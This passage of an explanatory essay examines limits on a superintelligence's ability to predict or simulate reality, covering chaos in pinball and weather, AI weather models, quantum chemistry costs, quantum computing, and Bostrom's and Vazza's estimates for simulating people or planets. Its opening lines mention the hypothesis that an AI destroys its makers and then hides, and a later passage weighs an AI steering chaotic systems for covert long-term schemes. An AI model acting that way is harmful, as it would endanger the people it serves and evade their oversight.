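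The theory that AI destroys civilisations is also not enough to explain why we see no sign of aliens. A superintelligence that destroyed its makers and then expanded through space would be as visible as they would have been, so the theory works only if the AI then dies out, stays at home or hides.

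## Simulating reality: prediction and artificial worlds

An AI that never left its home solar system could still use a star's worth of power for computing, and some writers expect it to simulate whole worlds. That expectation combines two claims. One is that the AI could simulate the real world accurately enough to foresee events and design machines without testing them. The other is that it could create an artificial world rich enough to live in. These would require very different amounts of computing, because a prediction has to match reality, while an artificial world only has to convince whoever is inside it.

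### How chaos limits prediction

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that no amount of intelligence could calculate the whole future of our universe, mainly because chaos makes small errors grow exponentially. The paper is a reply to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intelligence that could calculate the whole future because it knew every force in nature and the position of every object.

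Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day, and the forecast becomes useless once the error is about 1,000 times its starting size. The forecast will last ten days. To make it last 20 days, the starting measurements must be 1,000 times as accurate, and for 30 days, a million times as accurate.

In *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) considers a ball bouncing between three round discs, each 2 centimetres in radius, with gaps of 5 centimetres between them. If two balls approach a disc on parallel paths a tiny distance apart, they hit its curved edge at slightly different angles and leave in slightly different directions. By the next disc, the distance between them has grown by a factor of at least 2*L*/*R*, where *L* is the gap and *R* is the radius, or 5 here. An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, and nobody can then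 say whether the ball will hit the next disc.

Heninger is wrong to say that quantum uncertainty rules out a smaller starting error for something as heavy as a pinball, which weighs about 80 grams. The uncertainty principle would let someone fix its path to within about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, ten million times finer than an atom. But the extra precision would let someone predict only ten more bounces, so the mistake hardly weakens the argument.

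Heninger and Johnson conclude that even a superintelligence couldn't do much better than people at some tasks. They accept that averages are often predictable even when the details aren't. Nobody can forecast the temperature in London on a particular day next year, but July will be warmer than January. In some chaotic systems, though, the averages also change unpredictably. They think the human brain may amplify tiny uncertainties too, which would make people harder to manipulate. This is speculative, since they also say nobody knows whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic.

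### Steering instead of predicting

Many readers accepted the mathematics but rejected the conclusion about skill. One reader, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, objected that the calculation describes a ball that nobody is controlling. Heninger himself explains that professional players catch the ball on the flippers and aim for ramps that return it, which keeps it out of the chaotic part of the table.

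Someone who could nudge the ball after every bounce would only have to predict one bounce ahead. An error of a tenth of a millimetre would grow to half a millimetre before the next correction, and the game could go on indefinitely. The same reader cites fusion experiments, where fast control systems hold a chaotic plasma in place without predicting it far ahead.

*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* adds that the argument from chaos would also rule out successful human planning, yet people make plans that work in a chaotic world. Anyone claiming that a superintelligence couldn't plan much better would have to show that people have already found nearly all of the world's predictable patterns.

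Steering has limits too, because it requires continual access. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* pointed out that you can't keep controlling a chaotic system once you lose contact with it. Another noted that opponents with fast controls of their own could cancel out a small push. To start a hurricane next month by nudging the air today, an AI would need month-long forecasts of the weather with and without the nudge. Chaos is therefore a serious obstacle to subtle, long-term schemes carried out without further intervention, but a minor one for an AI that can keep correcting its course.

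### The weather as a test

Forecasts of day-to-day weather are useful for about ten days. A 2019 study led by the meteorologist Fuqing Zhang found that starting data ten times as accurate would extend this to about 15 days. Zhang's co-author Kerry Emanuel of MIT puts the limit at "around two weeks" in Penn State's *Predictability limit*.

If errors always doubled at the same rate, data a hundred times as accurate would give a forecast of 20 days. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the atmosphere is harder to predict than that, because errors in small features such as single clouds grow faster than errors in large storms. Suppose halving the size of the smallest features we can measure adds five days to the forecast, and each further halving adds 63 per cent as much as the one before, roughly the ratio in the standard theory of turbulence. The gains are then 5 days, 3.2, 2,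 1.3 and so on, and they never add up to more than 13.5 days, even for a superintelligence with perfect instruments.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged this view using GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. They repeatedly adjusted the model's starting data to bring its forecasts closer to the observed weather. Across 732 starting times in 2020, this cut the error at ten days by an average of 86 per cent. When they fitted a smaller set of forecasts to 32 days of weather, those forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days.

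Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting data required knowing the outcome. Vonich and Hakim claimed only that such starting data exist, so the atmosphere must be predictable for at least that long. But when they gave the adjusted data to a second model, Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21 per cent, on day four, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast. Many of the adjustments had apparently compensated for GraphCast's faults.

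In a later paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting data alone and instead fitted GraphCast with a small correction that had about a four-hundredth as many parameters as the model. The error at ten days again fell by about 86 per cent. If changing either the data or the model works equally well, the improvement can't show which of them was wrong. They then accepted changes to the data only when these helped both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. GraphCast's average improvement from the new data dropped from 79 per cent to 31, while Pangu-Weather's rose from 14 to 21. They now say they are less sure that the 30-day result reveals a longer limit on prediction, because some of it may be overfitting, or matching the quirks of one particular month.

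*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that errors in AI weather models don't show the very fast early growth that Lorenz described, and traced this to training data that omit small, fast features. This omission improves the forecasts. A version of Pangu-Weather that moves ahead in 24-hour steps gives skilful forecasts for 9.3 days, but a version with one-hour steps does so for only 2 days. The coarser model learns the average effect of small features without the errors they would introduce. So an AI might predict large events less accurately if it simulated more detail.

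The same research also gives sceptics a reason for caution. Hassanzadeh and colleagues recall an earlier estimate that forecasting the weather from past records alone would require 10³⁰ years of data. AI models make forecasts using about 40 years of data, because they learn general patterns and don't have to find a past day that matches today.

Longer forecasts are possible if they are less specific. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine AI models for a simulated year, and some became unstable, drifted or failed to reproduce the seasons. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained a model to predict only the slowly changing parts of the weather. The model did about as well as the leading European physics-based system, and better on several measures five to six weeks ahead.

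### Calculating what matter will do

Designing a material on a computer is a different kind of prediction, limited mainly by the number of possible states. A quantum system can be in a combination of all its possible states at once, so an exact description needs a number for each state. For *n* particles with two states each, that is 2ⁿ numbers. Fifty such particles need about 10¹⁵ numbers, which would fill 18 million gigabytes of memory. Three hundred need more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe, so even a star-sized computer couldn't store them.

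Real molecules reach this limit quickly. In 2024 researchers at Fujitsu made an exact calculation for propane, a molecule of three carbon and eight hydrogen atoms, using the smallest standard set of orbitals (the regions that electrons can occupy). The 26 electrons could be arranged in 1.3 trillion ways. For butane, which has one more carbon atom and two more hydrogens, the same method would have to handle 11,000 times as many arrangements.

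Chemists rarely need the exact answer. In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the lowest energy of a group of electrons depends only on how densely they are spread through space. Density functional theory, the method built on this proof, can handle hundreds or thousands of atoms because doubling the number of electrons makes the calculation only about eight times as long. But the proof doesn't give the formula that connects density to energy, so chemists use approximations. In 2025 Microsoft researchers trained a neural network to produce a better approximation and reported very accurate results for small molecules.

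The rate of a reaction depends exponentially on the energy needed to start it, so at room temperature an error of 0.1 electronvolts, which is common with these methods, makes the predicted rate wrong by a factor of about 50. More accurate methods exist, but with the one chemists usually treat as the standard, doubling the size of a molecule makes the calculation take about 128 times as long. The usual approximations are least reliable when many electrons strongly affect each other, as in some magnets and superconductors.

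### What quantum computers could add

Richard Feynman suggested in 1981 that a machine made of quantum parts could imitate quantum matter without this exponential growth in computation. Such a computer stores information in qubits, which can combine 0 and 1, so 300 qubits can represent a state that would take 2³⁰⁰ ordinary numbers to describe. For many systems, the number of steps the computer needs to simulate changes over time grows only moderately with the system's size. However, each measurement of the qubits gives only one outcome, and for some materials the time needed to find the state of lowest energy would probably grow exponentially with size, even on a quantum computer.

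Today's quantum computers are still too small and make too many errors for most of chemistry. Quantinuum's Helios, launched in November 2025, has 98 qubits and makes about one error in every 1,300 operations on a pair of qubits. A standard target is the cluster of iron, molybdenum and sulphur atoms that some bacteria use to make fertiliser from air. In 2021 Google's Ryan Babbush and his colleagues estimated that calculating the cluster's energy would take about four days on a machine with four million qubits of ordinary quality, most of them correcting errors in the others. In 2025 the French company Alice & Bob estimated that the calculation would need 99,000 qubits of a type it is still developing. IBM plans a machine for 2029 with 200 error-corrected qubits, about a tenth of what the 2021 calculation requires.

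Ordinary computers are improving too. In 2023 IBM simulated a magnetic material on 127 qubits and presented the result as evidence that quantum computers could be useful before they had error correction. Within weeks, other researchers reproduced the results on ordinary computers. The same year, the chemist Garnet Chan and his colleagues looked for evidence that quantum computers have an exponential advantage in finding the lowest energies of molecules, and found none. Quantum computers may still be much faster at this, and they have a clearer advantage in simulating how matter changes over time.

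Even perfectly accurate energy calculations wouldn't remove the need for experiments. To follow atoms as they move, a simulation has to advance in steps of about 10⁻¹⁵ seconds. The fastest special-purpose computers manage around a million steps a second, so simulating one second inside a furnace would take more than 30 years. Adding processors lets a simulation include more atoms but not cover more time, because each step depends on the last. Researchers can skip ahead to rare events, but they need some idea of which events matter. This is one reason AI systems have proposed crystals much faster than laboratories can make them.

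A superintelligence could reduce the problem by choosing materials whose properties are easy to calculate, as Drexler did with his stiff diamond parts. It could reliably predict the strength of a perfect crystal. It would have much more trouble predicting how to make the crystal, which defects would form and how the material would age, so it would most need to test these.

### What it would cost to simulate people

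An artificial world can avoid most of these calculations. The best-known estimate of the computing power it would need comes from *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003). Bostrom argues that at least one of three things is true: humanity will very likely die out before it becomes technologically mature, mature civilisations hardly ever simulate their ancestors, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation. The argument depends on mature civilisations having enough computing power to run such simulations, so he estimated how much they would need.

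Bostrom estimated that all human thought so far took 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations, a figure Big Think repeats. He multiplied 100 billion people by 50 years each, 30 million seconds a year, and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations a second for each brain. Those numbers actually multiply to about 10³⁴ to 10³⁷, but the factor of ten doesn't affect the argument. According to PBS's *Are we living in someone else’s fantasy?*, a planet-sized computer doing 10⁴² operations a second could simulate all of human history in about a millionth of a second. The figure is modest even without such a computer. On today's AI chips, 10³⁶ operations would use as much energy as humanity does in about 160 years.

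This estimate covers almost nothing except brains. Bostrom assumes that the computer would simulate only what people notice. It could leave the inside of the Earth blank, store distant stars as points of light, and fill in microscopic details when somebody used a microscope. If someone noticed a mistake, it could edit their memory. He also assumes that a brain running on a computer would be conscious, which many philosophers dispute. Without consciousness, the computer would simulate people in great detail, but nobody would experience living in the simulation.

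Leaving out unobserved details is hard because they can have visible effects. A hidden crack in a wing, for example, may cause a crash ten years later. The computer would have to track the crack all along or generate a plausible one afterwards that was consistent with every earlier inspection. Computers inside the simulation also have to give the right answers, so the simulation would need more computing power as the simulated people built more of them.

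A simulated history doesn't have to match the real one. Recovering the real past would be much harder, because friction and mixing destroy the evidence. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained AI models to run the weather backwards, the backward forecasts were skilful for only 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for forward forecasts.

### What it would cost to simulate a planet

Franco Vazza, an astrophysicist at the University of Bologna, reached a very different answer in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2025). He considered simulating the whole visible universe, the Earth alone, and the Earth at low resolution, and found that every version would need either an impossible or a "(literally) astronomically large" amount of energy.

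The calculation for the Earth starts from the Bekenstein bound, the most information that an object of a given size and energy can hold, which for the Earth is about 10⁷⁵ bits. By Landauer's formula, erasing each bit once at 3 kelvin would take 2.8 × 10⁵² joules, equivalent to the mass of about 160,000 suns. The low-resolution simulation has to be fine enough to reproduce observations of high-energy neutrinos, particles that can pass through the planet. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Vazza Overstates Constraints on the Simulation* (2025) notes that, by Vazza's calculations, even a black hole used as a computer couldn't run that simulation in real time.

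The table compares these figures with Bostrom's. It uses Landauer's minimum at 3 kelvin throughout and assumes that each operation in a brain erases ten bits.

| What the computer handles | Bits | Minimum energy to erase them once |
|---|---|---|
| All human thought so far, at 10³⁶ operations | 10³⁷ | What humanity uses in 14 seconds |
| Every atom in the Earth at one instant, at 100 bits each | 10⁵² | What the Sun gives off in 16 minutes |
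| The most information the Earth could hold | 10⁷⁵ | The mass of 160,000 suns |

Vazza's total for the Earth is 38 orders of magnitude larger than Bostrom's because it covers simulating the whole planet, whereas Bostrom's covers simulating its people. Edge and Brown (2026) published a reply to Vazza in the same journal. *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, a newsletter post about the reply, praises Vazza's physics but says that it doesn't address Bostrom's basic premise. This seems right, because a neutrino detector picks up only a tiny share of the particles that cross it, and a simulation of the kind Bostrom describes could generate those few signals without tracking any particles through the Earth.

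The middle row also shows that a record of every atom in the Earth would need 23 orders of magnitude fewer bits than the Bekenstein bound allows. Vazza is still right about detailed simulations. Nobody in a universe like ours could copy a planet atom by atom and run it in real time with any technology proposed so far. If the computer updated every atom each 10⁻¹⁵ seconds and erased the old record, one simulated second would take as much energy as the Sun gives off in about 30 billion years. Reversible computing could in principle avoid most of that energy use, but even this record represents atoms as simple balls and leaves out their quantum behaviour.

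### The argument from undecidability

In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025), Mir Faizal, Lawrence Krauss and two colleagues argue that no computer of any size could simulate our universe. They start from Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A complete theory of physics, they say, would be such a set of axioms, from which space and time emerge. It would therefore leave some physical facts out of reach of any step-by-step procedure. Since a computer simulation is a step-by-step procedure, they conclude that the universe can't be a simulation.

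The argument's weak point is the move from proving things to simulating them. In the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, squares on a grid turn on or off according to a few simple rules. No procedure can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out. Yet a laptop can run the game perfectly, because computing the next step doesn't require an answer to that question. A simulated universe could contain undecidable questions in the same way.

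Faizal, Krauss and their colleagues would be right if some measurable quantity had a value that no computer could calculate, even approximately. In 2015 Toby Cubitt and two colleagues proved that no procedure can always tell whether an idealised material has an energy gap above its lowest state. But the proof applies to infinitely large materials, and a computer with enough time could work out the answer for any finite piece. No experiment has found a quantity that can't be computed, and instruments with limited precision couldn't distinguish an exact universe from a good enough approximation.

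David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute has used a theorem from computer science to argue that, if the laws of physics are computable, a universe could in principle contain a computer that simulates that whole universe, including the computer itself. His result does not account for energy or establish whether anyone could build such a machine.

### Generated worlds in 2026

AI companies already make small artificial worlds. In August 2025 Google DeepMind announced Genie 3, which turns a written description into a scene that a user can walk through, at 24 frames a second. The model was trained on video to predict what usually comes next, and it generates each frame from the earlier ones and the user's movements, without anyone programming the scene's geometry or physics. Google said that the scenes stay largely consistent for several minutes, and that the model can retain what a place looked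 like for about one minute. In January 2026 the company opened a version to paying subscribers in the United States and limited each visit to 60 seconds.

Google also reported that users can perform only a limited range of actions, that several characters in one scene don't interact reliably, and that text is often illegible. Longer visits are difficult because the model works from its own output, so small mistakes build up, as they do in long AI weather forecasts.

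Genie 3 does something close to what Bostrom imagined, because it computes only what the user is looking at. Its failures suggest that drawing the visible part of a world is easier than keeping track of the rest. A simulation of a 70-year life would have to keep every room as its owner left it, over about 37 million minutes.

Other programs solve the memory problem by storing the world. Marble, which the company World Labs released in November 2025, produces three-dimensional scenes that keep their shape however long a visitor stays, but very little happens in them. Minecraft, a video game from 2011, can recreate the same vast landscape from a single number, so it has to store only what players change. Its worlds can stay consistent for years, but they lack fine detail because they are made of blocks a metre wide.
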